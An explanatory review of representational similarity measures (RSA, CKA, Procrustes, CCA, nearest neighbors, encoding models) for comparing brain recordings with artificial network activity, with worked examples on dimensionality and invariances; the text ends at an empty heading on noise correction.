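# Comparing neural activity in brains and artificial networks: the measures, their problems in high dimensions, and what they can show

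## What is compared, and why many dimensions make it hard

Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning compare brains with artificial neural networks by giving both the same stimuli, such as photographs or sentences, and recording the responses of many elements in each system. They compute a score for how alike the two sets of responses are. The approach took shape in 2008, when Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems through the distances between their responses to different stimuli. Researchers have since introduced many other scores, and now apply them to vision networks, language models and pairs of brains.

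Neuroscientists compare networks with brains because a network can serve as a hypothesis about a brain area. Engineers know which objective they trained a network on, but nobody knows for certain what a given patch of cortex is for. If a network trained to name objects develops activity like that of a visual area, this looks like evidence that the area serves object recognition. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) traces this inference through several influential papers. In one, Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) found that the language models best at predicting the next word also best explained recordings from human language areas, and concluded that those areas are tuned for prediction.

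AI safety researchers, by contrast, want to know whether a network's internal categories resemble ours. If they do, it should be easier to find the network's counterpart of a concept such as "person" or "harm" and check how the network uses it. If the network categorizes things differently, an instruction phrased in human concepts may pick out something its author didn't mean.

### Two tables with no matching columns

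*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) provides an example of the data being compared. The team rendered 49 three-dimensional objects, seven from each of seven categories such as cars, fruits and faces. They made 40 images of each object, varying its position, size and rotation and using a different background every time, for 1,960 images in all. Two macaques saw each image for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. For each image and recording site, the team counted electrical spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared and averaged over 47 presentations. That gave 168 numbers per image, 58 from one monkey and 110 from the other. The team also ran the images through several vision networks,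 including one by Krizhevsky and colleagues whose next-to-last layer has 4,096 artificial neurons.

The result is a pair of response matrices, tables with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. A unit is any single measured channel: an artificial neuron, an isolated biological neuron, an electrode site that picks up several neurons at once, or a voxel, the smallest block of tissue that a brain scan measures separately. Papers do not always distinguish between these. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) lists 168 IT "neurons" in a widely used macaque dataset, but *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) describes the same channels as multiunit recordings. The monkeys' matrix, X, has one row for each of the M = 1,960 stimuli and N_X =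 168 columns. The network's matrix, Y, has the same 1,960 rows and N_Y = 4,096 columns.

Row 12 of X and row 12 of Y are responses to the same picture, but the columns of X and Y are not matched. Site 12 in a monkey has no particular link to artificial neuron 12, and may have no counterpart in the network at all. Even within one system, the order of the columns has no meaning, so most scores ignore it, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* explains (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023).

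One way around the missing correspondence is to treat each row as a point in a space with one axis per unit, where each unit's activity sets the position along its axis. Each point is the representation of one image, meaning the pattern of activity the image evokes across the population, and the 1,960 images together form a cloud. The representational geometry is the arrangement of that cloud, that is, which images lie close together, which lie far apart, and at what angles. Reordering the columns or rotating the cloud doesn't change the distances between images, so two clouds can have the same geometry even if one is in a space with 168 axes and the other in a space with 4,096. Some scores compare these geometries directly, while others fit a regression that predicts one table from the other.

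### Three numbers that go by the name "dimension"

A statement such as "the representation is high-dimensional" can refer to three quite different quantities.

The simplest measure of dimensionality is the number of units. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) calls this the ambient dimensionality. For the network layer it is 4,096. For a brain there are two such numbers, the number of units that exist and the number recorded. The second is far smaller, since human visual cortex has some four to six billion neurons.

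Dimensionality can also mean the number of directions in which the cloud of points spreads. If two units always rise and fall together, their points lie along a line, which is only one direction. Researchers call the number of such directions the effective or embedding dimensionality, and it is usually far smaller than the number of units.

The last is the number of properties in which the stimuli vary. In the images of Cadieu and colleagues, position takes two numbers, size one and rotation three. The images also differ in which of 49 objects they show and in their background, which has no obvious number of properties. The experimenter sets this number by choosing the images, so the responses may follow a simple pattern only because the stimuli are simple.

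These quantities can be very different. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe recordings by Chaudhuri and colleagues from cells in the mouse thalamus that track which way the animal's head points. Head direction is a single angle, so the population's activity lay on a ring. But the ring twisted through the space, and it took many more than one direction to contain it.

To measure how many directions the responses occupy, start by subtracting each unit's average across stimuli, which centers the cloud on the origin. Find the direction along which the points vary most and note the variance along it. Then find the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and continue until no variance remains. This is principal component analysis. The resulting list of variances, from largest to smallest, is the eigenspectrum, and its entries λ₁, λ₂, … are eigenvalues. The participation ratio condenses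 the list into one number:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Suppose the eigenvalues for three units are 4, 1 and 1. The square of their sum is 36 and the sum of their squares is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, so the participation ratio is 36/18 = 2. If the same total variance were spread evenly, as 2, 2 and 2, the ratio would be 36/12 = 3, and if it all lay along one direction, the ratio would be 1. Counting the nonzero eigenvalues would give 3 for the spectrum 4, 1, 1 and also for 4, 1, 0.0001, although the last direction in the second spectrum carries almost no variance. The participation ratio of the second spectrum is about 1.5. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading the ratio as a soft count for this reason, but also shows that the usual estimate depends heavily on the number of stimuli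 and neurons sampled.

A soft count of dimensions, such as the participation ratio, can be low even when many small dimensions together hold much of the variance. If 4,096 eigenvalues fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their participation ratio is only about 48, but the directions beyond the 48th hold about half of the total variance. Variance in real brains may fall off in a similar way. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, analyzed brain scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 natural scenes. They found that the variance followed a power law, the same general kind of decline, over almost four orders of magnitude in the number of directions. They infer that published estimates of the dimensionality of visual cortex probably reflect the size of each dataset more than any property of the brain.

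The evidence from mice is less settled. Earlier work reported that in mouse primary visual cortex, the i-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to 1/i. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) finds that the later eigenvalues fall faster than this, which makes the representation substantially lower-dimensional. The disagreement matters for comparisons with networks because many common scores weight directions by their variance. Gauthaman and colleagues point out that these scores depend mainly on the first few directions, so two systems could differ in all the later ones and still score well.

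### Random directions and perfect fits

Intuition from two or three dimensions fails in large spaces, and two of its failures bear on nearly every score.

One difficulty is that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with N axes, it is a sum of N products, each typically of size 1/N. For random directions, the signs of these products are random, so most of the sum cancels, typically leaving about √N × 1/N = 1/√N. This is 0.58 with three axes and 0.03 with 1,000, an angle within about two degrees of perpendicular. Elmoznino and Bonner describe this geometrically, noting that most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point one takes as the pole.

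How surprising a cosine is depends on the number of units. For two random directions among 168 units, the typical size of the cosine is 0.08, so a value of 0.1 could easily occur by chance. Among 4,096 units the typical size is 0.016, and 0.1 would be very unlikely by chance. Having many units can also make distances nearly equal. If 1,000 units responded to each image with an unrelated random pattern of the same overall strength, the distances between these patterns would differ from one another by only a percent or two, and a little measurement noise could change their order.

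Real responses, however, are not spread evenly over all axes, so the number of units is the wrong N to use for them. The typical cosine between two unrelated responses is instead roughly 1 divided by the square root of the participation ratio. For the 4,096 units with the 1/i spectrum, this gives 1/√48, or 0.14, so a cosine of 0.1 is again unremarkable. Estimating how much similarity to expect by chance therefore requires the eigenspectrum as well as the number of units.

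The other failure occurs in regression, when a researcher tries to reproduce the responses of one monkey site as a weighted sum of the network's units. Each image supplies one equation, and each unit supplies one adjustable weight. When there are more weights than equations, an exact solution exists for almost any set of responses. Suppose there are two images and three units, and the units' responses are (1, 0, 2) to the first image and (0, 1, 1) to the second. The weights 5, −3 and 0 perfectly reproduce site responses of 5 and −3, and the weights 70, 12 and 0 perfectly reproduce responses of 70 and 12. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the two systems are related, because random numbers could be fitted just as well as the monkey's responses.

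Cadieu and colleagues were in this position, with 4,096 network units and only 1,960 images. They fitted their regressions on 80% of the images and scored the predictions on the other 20%, so success was not guaranteed.

Newer datasets differ in whether images outnumber the recorded sites or units. Papale, Wang and colleagues, in *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*, recorded macaque responses to more than 25,000 images, but *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), which uses those recordings, retains only 117 reliable IT sites in one monkey and 141 in the other. *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence* has 8,794 macaque units and 1,000 images, so the brain recordings themselves have enough columns for a linear regression to fit any set of values across those images.

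### Same information, same arrangement, same mechanism

Even a score free of these problems doesn't show in what way the brain and the network are similar. People who report a high score may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the two systems carry the same information. Taken literally, this is almost empty, because the pixels of an image already contain everything a visual system could extract from it. So researchers usually test what a linear readout, a weighted sum of the units, can recover. On this test, Cadieu and colleagues found that a simple model of the first visual area did little better than chance at sorting their images into the seven categories. The best network, by Zeiler and Fergus, matched IT after the team gave both the same number of units and added noise to the network to match the recordings. But using weighted sums is a convention, and Jazayeri and Ostojic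 caution that there is no prior reason to assume that higher brain areas read each other's signals this way.

A stronger claim is that the systems arrange the information in the same way. Multiplying one unit's activity by 100 removes no information, because a readout can divide that unit's weight by 100. But it changes the geometry, because distances between images now depend almost entirely on that unit. Information and arrangement are less separate than this example suggests, since *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that many standard scores can be rewritten as comparisons of the best linear readouts from each system.

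In the 2014 experiment, whether the Zeiler and Fergus network matched IT depended on the test. The network equaled IT at sorting the images but predicted less than 60% of the explainable variance in the IT responses. Recordings from V4, an earlier visual area, were far worse than the network for sorting images but about as good for predicting IT. When the team compared distances between the 49 objects, the network matched IT more closely than V4 did, but less closely than one half of the IT sites matched the other half.

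The strongest claim is that both systems compute their responses by the same mechanism, meaning the same steps. A response matrix is poor evidence for this because it contains only the results of a computation, not the steps, yet many readers take a high score to establish it. A lookup table that stored the network's 4,096 numbers for each of the 1,960 images would have the same response matrix Y, and so the same score against the monkeys, although it does no visual processing and has no entry for a new picture. Cadieu and colleagues left open whether their networks rely on mechanisms like those of the primate visual system, and said only that performance alone could no longer rule it out.

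## Measures that compare the arrangement of responses

Comparing two arrangements of responses requires deciding which differences to ignore. The order of the columns in Y clearly shouldn't matter. It is less clear whether a score should change if one system responds three times as strongly as the other to some property of the stimuli. The common scores often disagree because they don't all ignore the same differences.

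A score is invariant to a change if making that change to either response matrix leaves the score the same. Klabunde and colleagues list the changes that researchers most often want to disregard: reordering the units, rotating or reflecting the cloud of points, shifting the whole cloud, and multiplying every response by the same number. Some researchers also want to disregard any invertible linear transformation, which is any reversible mixture of rotating, stretching and shearing. The drawback of any invariance is that two systems that differ only by such a change get the same score as two identical systems.

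A small example makes the price visible. Systems X and Y have two units each and respond to four stimuli, A to D:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Y | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |

In X the responses to the stimuli form the corners of a square, and in Y they form the corners of a rectangle three times as wide as it is high. Both systems separate the stimuli by the same two properties, but in Y the first property has three times the range of the second. Each unit's responses average to zero, so both sets of points are centered.

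### Tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts inside each system. For every pair of stimuli, compute the distance between the two response patterns and enter it in an M by M table. Then list the distances from both tables in the same order and correlate the two lists:

RSA = correlation between d_X(i, j) and d_Y(i, j) over all pairs of stimuli i < j

M stimuli form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, or about 1.9 million for the 1,960 images that Cadieu and colleagues used. According to *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), the table captures which distinctions between stimuli a system emphasizes and which it de-emphasizes. Both tables have one row and one column per stimulus, so researchers can compare them without matching voxels to neurons. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used this early on to compare human brain scans with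 recordings from single neurons in monkeys, as the review *Representational maps in the brain* describes.

RSA is a family of scores. The benchmark paper *ReSi* (2024) leaves two functions open in its definition, one that compares responses to different stimuli within a system and one that compares the resulting tables. Many neuroscientists measure the distance between two response patterns as 1 minus their Pearson correlation, then compare the tables with Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the entries. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* uses both.

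In X, the Euclidean distances between the four points are 2 for the sides of the square and 2.83 for the diagonals. In Y, they are 2 for the short sides, 6 for the long sides and 6.32 for the diagonals. The diagonals are the longest distances in both systems, but the four sides are equal only in X. Spearman's correlation between the two lists of distances is 0.87. Pearson's correlation, which uses the distances themselves rather than their ranks, is 0.56.

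Stretching the square by 1% breaks the tie between its sides and lowers the rank-based score to 0.87, and stretching it a hundredfold gives the same score. With Euclidean distances and Spearman's correlation, RSA is invariant to rotation, reflection, shifts, uniform scaling and anything else that keeps the distances in the same order. It therefore does not measure how much longer one distance is than another.

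Using 1 minus Pearson's correlation as the distance removes each pattern's average across units and its overall strength, so doubling every unit's response to a stimulus doesn't change the score. But a rotation that mixes the units can now change it. This version can't be computed for the four points, because the pattern (1, 1) doesn't vary across units and so its correlation with any other pattern is undefined.

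### Tables of inner products

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead of distances. The inner product of two patterns is the sum of the products of their values at each unit. It is large when both patterns are strong and point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions. Once the columns of X are centered, the table of all these inner products is the similarity matrix K_X = XXᵀ.

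Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed the measure for comparing neural networks. In its linear form it is the cosine of the angle between K_X and K_Y when each table is treated as one long list of numbers:

linear CKA = sum of (K_X × K_Y, entry by entry) / (‖K_X‖ ‖K_Y‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the four points, one row of each table is enough, because the other rows contain the same numbers in a different order. The inner products of A with A, B, C and D are 2, 0, 0 and −2 in X, and 10, 8, −8 and −10 in Y. The cosine between these lists is 40/(√8 × √328), or 0.78. It is below 1 mostly because of pairs such as A and B, which are perpendicular in X but nearly parallel in Y.

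Linear CKA is invariant to rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, and centering makes it invariant to shifts, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues show why by rewriting the formula in terms of principal components. CKA compares every component of X with every component of Y, squares the overlap between their values across stimuli, and weights the result by the product of the two variances. A component with a hundredth of the variance therefore has very little influence.

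RSA and CKA grew up in neuroscience and machine learning, and many researchers regard them as separate methods. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that they largely coincide once RSA includes a centering step. The argument is short. The squared Euclidean distance between stimuli i and j is

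D(i, j) = K(i, i) + K(j, j) − 2K(i, j)

Centering the table D makes each of its rows and columns sum to zero. The term K(i, i) is constant along a row and K(j, j) is constant down a column, so centering removes both and leaves −2 times the centered similarity matrix. The factor −2 appears for both systems and cancels, so the cosine between the centered distance tables equals linear CKA. For the four points, the cosine between the tables of squared distances is 0.91 before centering and 0.78 after.

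Centering matters most when two systems have nothing in common. Distances are never negative, so two uncentered tables of distances tend to look alike even when the systems are unrelated. Suppose three stimuli lie at −1, 1 and 0 on a line in one system and at 1, 1 and −2 in the other. The responses are uncorrelated and CKA is 0, but the cosine between the raw tables of squared distances is 1/3. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane brings this cosine below 1/3. Williams leaves open whether centering is always desirable.

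The equivalence is useful because results about one measure carry over to the other. For example, *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) applies its analysis of CKA to centered RSA. But the proof covers squared Euclidean distances and a cosine comparison, not the rank correlations that neuroscientists often use. The two methods can also give slightly different results in practice. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of people viewing scenes, repeated its RSA analysis with CKA, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. CKA gave higher alignment for a region in lateral occipitotemporal cortex and lower alignment for early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

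### Fitting one cloud to the other

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) divide similarity measures into those that compare stimulus-by-stimulus tables, as RSA and CKA do, and those that fit an explicit mapping between the units of the two systems. Procrustes distance, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and regression scores all fit a mapping, but the mapping for regression scores runs in only one direction.

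To compute the Procrustes distance, rotate and reflect the cloud Y until it lies as close to X as possible, then measure the gaps that remain:

Procrustes distance = minimum over rotations and reflections Q of ‖X − YQ‖

The two clouds need the same number of axes, so if one matrix has fewer columns than the other, one can add columns of zeros to it. For the recordings and network layer in Cadieu and colleagues' study, that would mean adding 3,928 columns of zeros to the 168 columns for the recording sites.

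No trial and error is necessary to find the best rotation. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, use a classical result that builds it directly from the singular vectors of XᵀY, which pair each direction in one system with a matching direction in the other. The singular values measure how strongly the two systems covary along these paired directions, and their sum is the overlap between X and the rotated Y. Dividing this overlap by the sizes of the two clouds removes overall scale and gives a cosine:

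Procrustes cosine = (sum of the singular values of XᵀY) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

The square and the rectangle already line up, so no rotation brings them closer. Each corner of the rectangle is 2 units from its counterpart in the square, so the Procrustes distance is √(4 × 2²) = 4. For the cosine, XᵀY has 12 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values sum to 16. Dividing this by the product of the clouds' sizes, √8 and √40, gives 16/√320, or 0.89. This cosine has the same invariances as linear CKA, so invariance alone can't explain why CKA is lower, at 0.78.

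CCA, which allows a looser fit, finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units whose values across the stimuli correlate best. It then finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and continues until it has as many pairs as the smaller system has dimensions. The correlations within these pairs are called canonical correlations, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, and researchers usually report their mean or the mean of their squares. In the example, the first unit takes the values 1, 1, −1, −1 in X and 3, 3, −3, −3 in Y, so their correlation is 1. The second unit takes the same values in both systems. Both canonical correlations are therefore 1, and so is the score.

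Williams and colleagues show that CCA amounts to whitening each cloud, which means rescaling it to have equal variance in every direction, and then doing a Procrustes fit. Whitening turns the rectangle into the square. They also define a family of measures that whiten by different amounts, from none (the Procrustes fit) to full (CCA).

CCA is invariant to every invertible linear transformation, and researchers disagree about whether this is desirable. Raghu and colleagues, who used CCA to compare networks in 2017, argued that it is, because the next layer's weights can undo such a transformation and leave the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that the scale of a direction carries information. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to learn from high-variance directions first, and networks trained from different random starting points end up with similar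 large principal components. A measure with this invariance gives the same score whether two networks match only in their large components or only in their small ones.

They also prove that this invariance makes the score useless for wide layers. If a system has at least as many units as there are stimuli, some linear transformation will usually turn its responses into any other set of responses of the same size, so every such system gets the same score. For the macaque data described earlier, with 8,794 units and 1,000 images, CCA would generally give a perfect score to any layer with more than 1,000 units, even if the layer's responses were random.

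Two variants of CCA try to reduce this problem. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first keeps only the largest principal components, enough to explain a fixed share of the variance, often 99%. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every canonical correlation but gives more weight to those that account for more of one system's activity. Neither changes the result for the four points, because both canonical correlations are 1 and any weighted average of them is also 1.

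### Why one pair of systems gets several scores

The principal directions of X and Y line up in the four-point example, so it is easy to see why the measures disagree. The variances along these two directions are 1 and 1 in X, and 9 and 1 in Y. CKA is the cosine between these lists of variances, 10/(√2 × √82), or 0.78. The Procrustes cosine uses standard deviations, which are (1, 1) and (3, 1), and comes to 0.89. CKA is lower because squaring the standard deviations exaggerates the difference between the systems. CCA first whitens the responses, setting every variance to 1, which removes the difference and gives a similarity of 1.

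Preprocessing can have the same effect as the choice of measure. Many researchers divide each unit's responses by their standard deviation before the analysis. Here that step would turn Y into X, and every measure in this section that is defined for the four points would give a perfect score.

CCA does not always give the highest score. Suppose two systems respond to 1,000 stimuli. Each has half of its variance in one component, which is the same in both systems, and spreads the other half evenly over 100 components that are unrelated to those of the other system. One of the 101 canonical correlations is 1 and the rest are 0, so CCA gives about 0.01. The Procrustes cosine is 0.5, the share of variance that the systems have in common. CKA is 0.99, because it squares the variances, and the squares of 100 small numbers add up to very little. Brain data can resemble this example, since they often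 have a few strong components and many weak ones. CKA can then be near 1 even if half of the variance in each system is unrelated to the other.

### Shared neighbors

All the measures so far depend on the whole cloud. Mutual nearest neighbors is a local measure. For each stimulus, find the k stimuli whose responses lie closest to its own in X, do the same in Y, and count how many appear in both sets:

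score = average over stimuli of (number of shared neighbors) / k

The score is 1 if every stimulus has the same k neighbors in both systems. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses, it depends only on which stimuli are neighbors, not how far away they are. It is therefore invariant to rotation, shifts, uniform scaling and any other distortion that preserves the neighbor sets. If the responses to all the animal pictures moved ten times farther from the responses to all the vehicle pictures, the score would normally stay the same, but that gap might dominate CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) computes both measures from the same pair of similarity matrices.

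This measure is not very informative with only four points. With k = 2, each stimulus has the same two nearest neighbors in both systems (B and C for A, for example), so the score is 1. But each stimulus has only three possible neighbors, so picking two at random would give 0.67 on average. With k = 1, the score depends on how one breaks the tie between B and C in the square.

The choice of k and the number of stimuli also affect results in large datasets. Huh and colleagues used the measure with k = 10 in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that different AI models are converging on a common representation. Alignment between vision and language models rose as the models improved, but reached only 0.16. The paper leaves open whether that is strong alignment plus noise or weak alignment. With 1,024 stimuli, neighbors chosen at random would give about 0.01, so 0.16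 is far above chance but also far from full agreement. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with about a million items and found that the link between alignment and language performance weakened. With more items, the ten nearest neighbors are much closer matches, so two models are less likely to have the same ones.

The table gives the results for the four points. "Rotation" includes reflecting the cloud and reordering the units.

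| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | Four points |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distances, Spearman) | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling, anything else that keeps the order of the distances | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling | 0.78 |
| Procrustes cosine | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling | 0.89 |
| CCA | Shift, any invertible linear transformation | 1 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors (k = 2) | Anything that keeps each stimulus's k nearest neighbors | 1 |

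### What the scores imply about readouts

A brain area that receives signals from X may form weighted sums of X's units, but it does not use a table of distances. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) connects the geometric scores to such weighted sums.

Let z be a task, meaning a list of M target values with one for each stimulus. A linear readout gives each unit a weight and produces the values Xw. Choose the weights w that maximize

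zᵀXw / M − ½ wᵀG_X w

The first term rewards agreement with the target and the second is a penalty, whose form depends on the matrix G_X. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights, G_X⁻¹Xᵀz / M. The readout itself is then H_X z, where

H_X = X G_X⁻¹ Xᵀ / M

The same steps for Y give the readout H_Y z. The inner product of the two readouts, zᵀH_X H_Y z, measures how well they agree on this task. If the targets for different stimuli are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average of zzᵀ over many random tasks is the identity matrix, so the average agreement is the trace of H_X H_Y. Dividing this trace by the geometric mean of each system's average agreement with itself gives a score between 0 and 1.

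The penalty determines which familiar score results. If G_X is the identity matrix, the penalty grows with the size of the weights, H_X is the similarity matrix divided by M, and the score is linear CKA. If G_X is the covariance matrix of X's units, the penalty depends on the variance of the readout's output, however large the weights are. The score is then the mean squared canonical correlation, at least when both systems have the same number of units and invertible covariance matrices.

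A target of 1 for point A, 0 for B and C, and −1 for D shows what the penalties do. With CKA's penalty, the readout from X is exactly 1, 0, 0, −1. The readout from Y is 5, 4, −4, −5, which barely separates A from B, because they differ only along Y's weak second axis and reading that axis well would take larger weights. The cosine between the two readouts is 0.78. CCA's penalty does not directly limit large weights, and both systems give 1, 0, 0, −1. Which score is more relevant to a brain therefore depends partly on whether strong synapses are a disadvantage there, which cannot be determined from the response matrices.

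The assumption that targets are uncorrelated is a strong one. It means that a task is as likely to give opposite values to two photographs of the same dog as to give them similar values, and few tasks that an animal faces are like that. Harvey and colleagues relax the assumption by replacing the trace of H_X H_Y with that of H_X K_z H_Y, where K_z describes which stimuli tend to have similar targets. Ordinary CKA corresponds to the extreme case in which no two stimuli do. If every task in the four-point example concerned only the first property, the normalized agreement under CKA's penalty would be 1 instead of 0.78.

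Procrustes distance is related to readouts by a bound. Scale the systems so that H_X and H_Y both have trace 1. Write d² for the average squared difference between the two readouts and P for the Procrustes distance between the responses after the matching normalization. Let R be the participation ratio of H_X − H_Y, computed from the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Harvey and colleagues prove that

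P⁴ / R ≤ d² ≤ (4P² − P⁴) / R

With this scaling R is at least 2, so a small Procrustes distance means the readouts agree closely on average. Close average agreement between readouts implies a small Procrustes distance only when R is small, which happens when the systems differ along few directions. In the example with 1,000 stimuli, R is 200. The average squared difference between readouts is 0.005, yet P² is 1, half of its largest possible value. A good Procrustes match is therefore stronger evidence of similarity than a good average match between readouts, and this advantage grows as the differences spread over more dimensions.

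### From scores to a map

A score for one pair of systems is hard to interpret alone, so researchers often compare dozens of brain areas or thousands of networks. To place them all on one map, they need distances that are consistent with one another. A distance is a metric if it is zero only for systems that count as equivalent, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from X to Z is never more than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z.

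Turning a similarity into a distance by subtracting it from 1 can break the third rule. If CKA is 0.866 between X and Y, 0.866 between Y and Z, and 0.5 between X and Z, the distances are 0.13, 0.13 and 0.5. The distance from X to Z is then greater than the sum of the other two, and a clustering program would have no consistent way to group the three. Williams and colleagues point out that CKA is a cosine, so its angle can be used as the distance instead. The angles here are about 30, 30 and 60 degrees, which satisfy the rule. Taking the angle also turns the mean canonical correlation into a metric.

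Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality because rotating two clouds together does not change the distance between them, and one rotation followed by another is also a rotation. Aligning Z with Y, and then rotating both to align Y with X, gives one possible alignment of Z with X. The best direct alignment is at least as good, so the distance from X to Z is at most the sum of the distances from X to Y and from Y to Z. Regression scores are not even symmetric, because predicting X from Y is a different problem from predicting Y from X.

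Violations of the triangle inequality occur in real data. Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions of the mouse brain, using responses to 1,600 frames of a film. With RSA and Spearman's correlation, 14 of the 1,128 pairs of regions violated the inequality. With a CCA-style distance, 1 minus the mean regularized correlation, 17 pairs violated it. In a large collection of artificial networks, about 10% of pairs violated it with the same distance. The practical harm in the mouse data was moderate, since clustering the regions with and without the repair produced trees that were about 85% similar.

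With a proper metric, the team could place the 48 regions as points in an ordinary space. About 20 dimensions were enough to keep 95% of the pairwise distances within roughly 5% of their true values, but a two-dimensional map distorted them badly. Cortical regions were separated from subcortical ones, and the layers of a single cortical area were close together. A region's position also predicted its place in the anatomical hierarchy, although the method had used only responses to the film. This is good evidence that the distances reflect real features of brain organization. However, the researchers caution that the geometry of responses may be only loosely related to the algorithm a network runs.

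Williams draws practical advice from this work in *Mind over metrics*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter. The essay describes a proper metric as the difference between "a number and a map." It also warns against confusing a model's ability to predict brain activity with its similarity to the brain, since a network may predict the recordings well even when the recordings predict the network badly. Williams criticizes ranking models on a single leaderboard and inventing metrics that barely differ from existing ones. The essay instead recommends reporting several measures and treating them as clues to a mechanism. For example, physiologists found that the thickness of one layer of the kidney tracks how well a species can concentrate its urine. This correlation mattered because it pointed to how the kidney concentrates urine.

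A single leaderboard is hard to justify because the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. CCA gives the square and the rectangle a perfect score and gives 0.01 to the two systems that share one large component, while CKA scores the second pair higher, 0.99 to 0.78. But reporting several measures lets researchers choose which one to emphasize after seeing the results. It also adds little when the measures are near-duplicates. For example, CKA and centered RSA on squared distances would give similar results even if both missed the difference that mattered.

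## Measures that predict one system's activity from the other's

Researchers who image human brains mostly use RSA, while physiologists who record from single cells mostly use regression, according to the xcorr blog post *How can a neural network be like the brain?* The physiologists fit an encoding model, a regression that predicts each brain response from a network's activations, and score it on stimuli left out of the fit.

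### Building an encoding model

The researcher first chooses a layer of the network and collects its activations to all M stimuli in the matrix Y. A convolutional network applies the same feature detectors at every position in an image, so a layer's activations to one image consist of a two-dimensional map for each detector. Flattening these maps into a row of Y can produce about a million columns, while most macaque datasets have at most a few tens of thousands of images.

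The regression needs a constraint because there are many more weights than images. One option is to reduce the number of dimensions in Y first. Elmoznino and Bonner did this using the software of Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings. They kept 1,000 principal components of each layer and then applied partial least squares, which finds a few combinations of the components (25 here) that covary strongly with the neural responses and uses only those in the regression.

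The number of dimensions kept when reducing the predictors can change the findings. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) predicted the brain activity of 66 people watching films from descriptions of the scenes. With 128 description features instead of 64, the predictions improved and extended into control and frontal regions. Some of this change may be an artifact of how the regression divided predictive power between the descriptions and a second set of visual features that overlapped with them.

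The other option is to keep the columns and penalize large weights. For a site with responses x, which is one column of X, ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimize

‖x − Yw‖² + α‖w‖²

over the training stimuli. The first term is the misfit, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Along a principal direction of Y whose squared values sum to s, ridge regression keeps only the fraction s/(s + α) of the unpenalized prediction. In the rectangle of the four-point example, s is 36 for the long axis and 4 for the short one. With α = 4, the regression keeps 90% of the prediction along the long axis and 50% along the short one. For a site that responds 2, 0, 0, −2 to the four stimuli, it predicts 1.4, 0.4, −0.4, −1.4. Ridge regression therefore favors whatever a network represents strongly, and most of the theory below follows from this.

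*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used the activity of 162 networks to predict recordings from two macaques that had each seen 22,248 pictures of objects. The researchers reduced each network's activity to 50 dimensions and divided the images into five parts. They fitted the regression on four parts and predicted responses to the fifth, repeating this until every part had served as the test. Within each training set, they tried 20 values of α between 0.01 and a million. The score was the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to the test images, averaged over sites and then over the two monkeys. It covers only about half of the recording sites, because they included only those that responded consistently when an image was repeated (157 of 320 in one monkey and 141 of 256 in the other).

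### Correcting for noise

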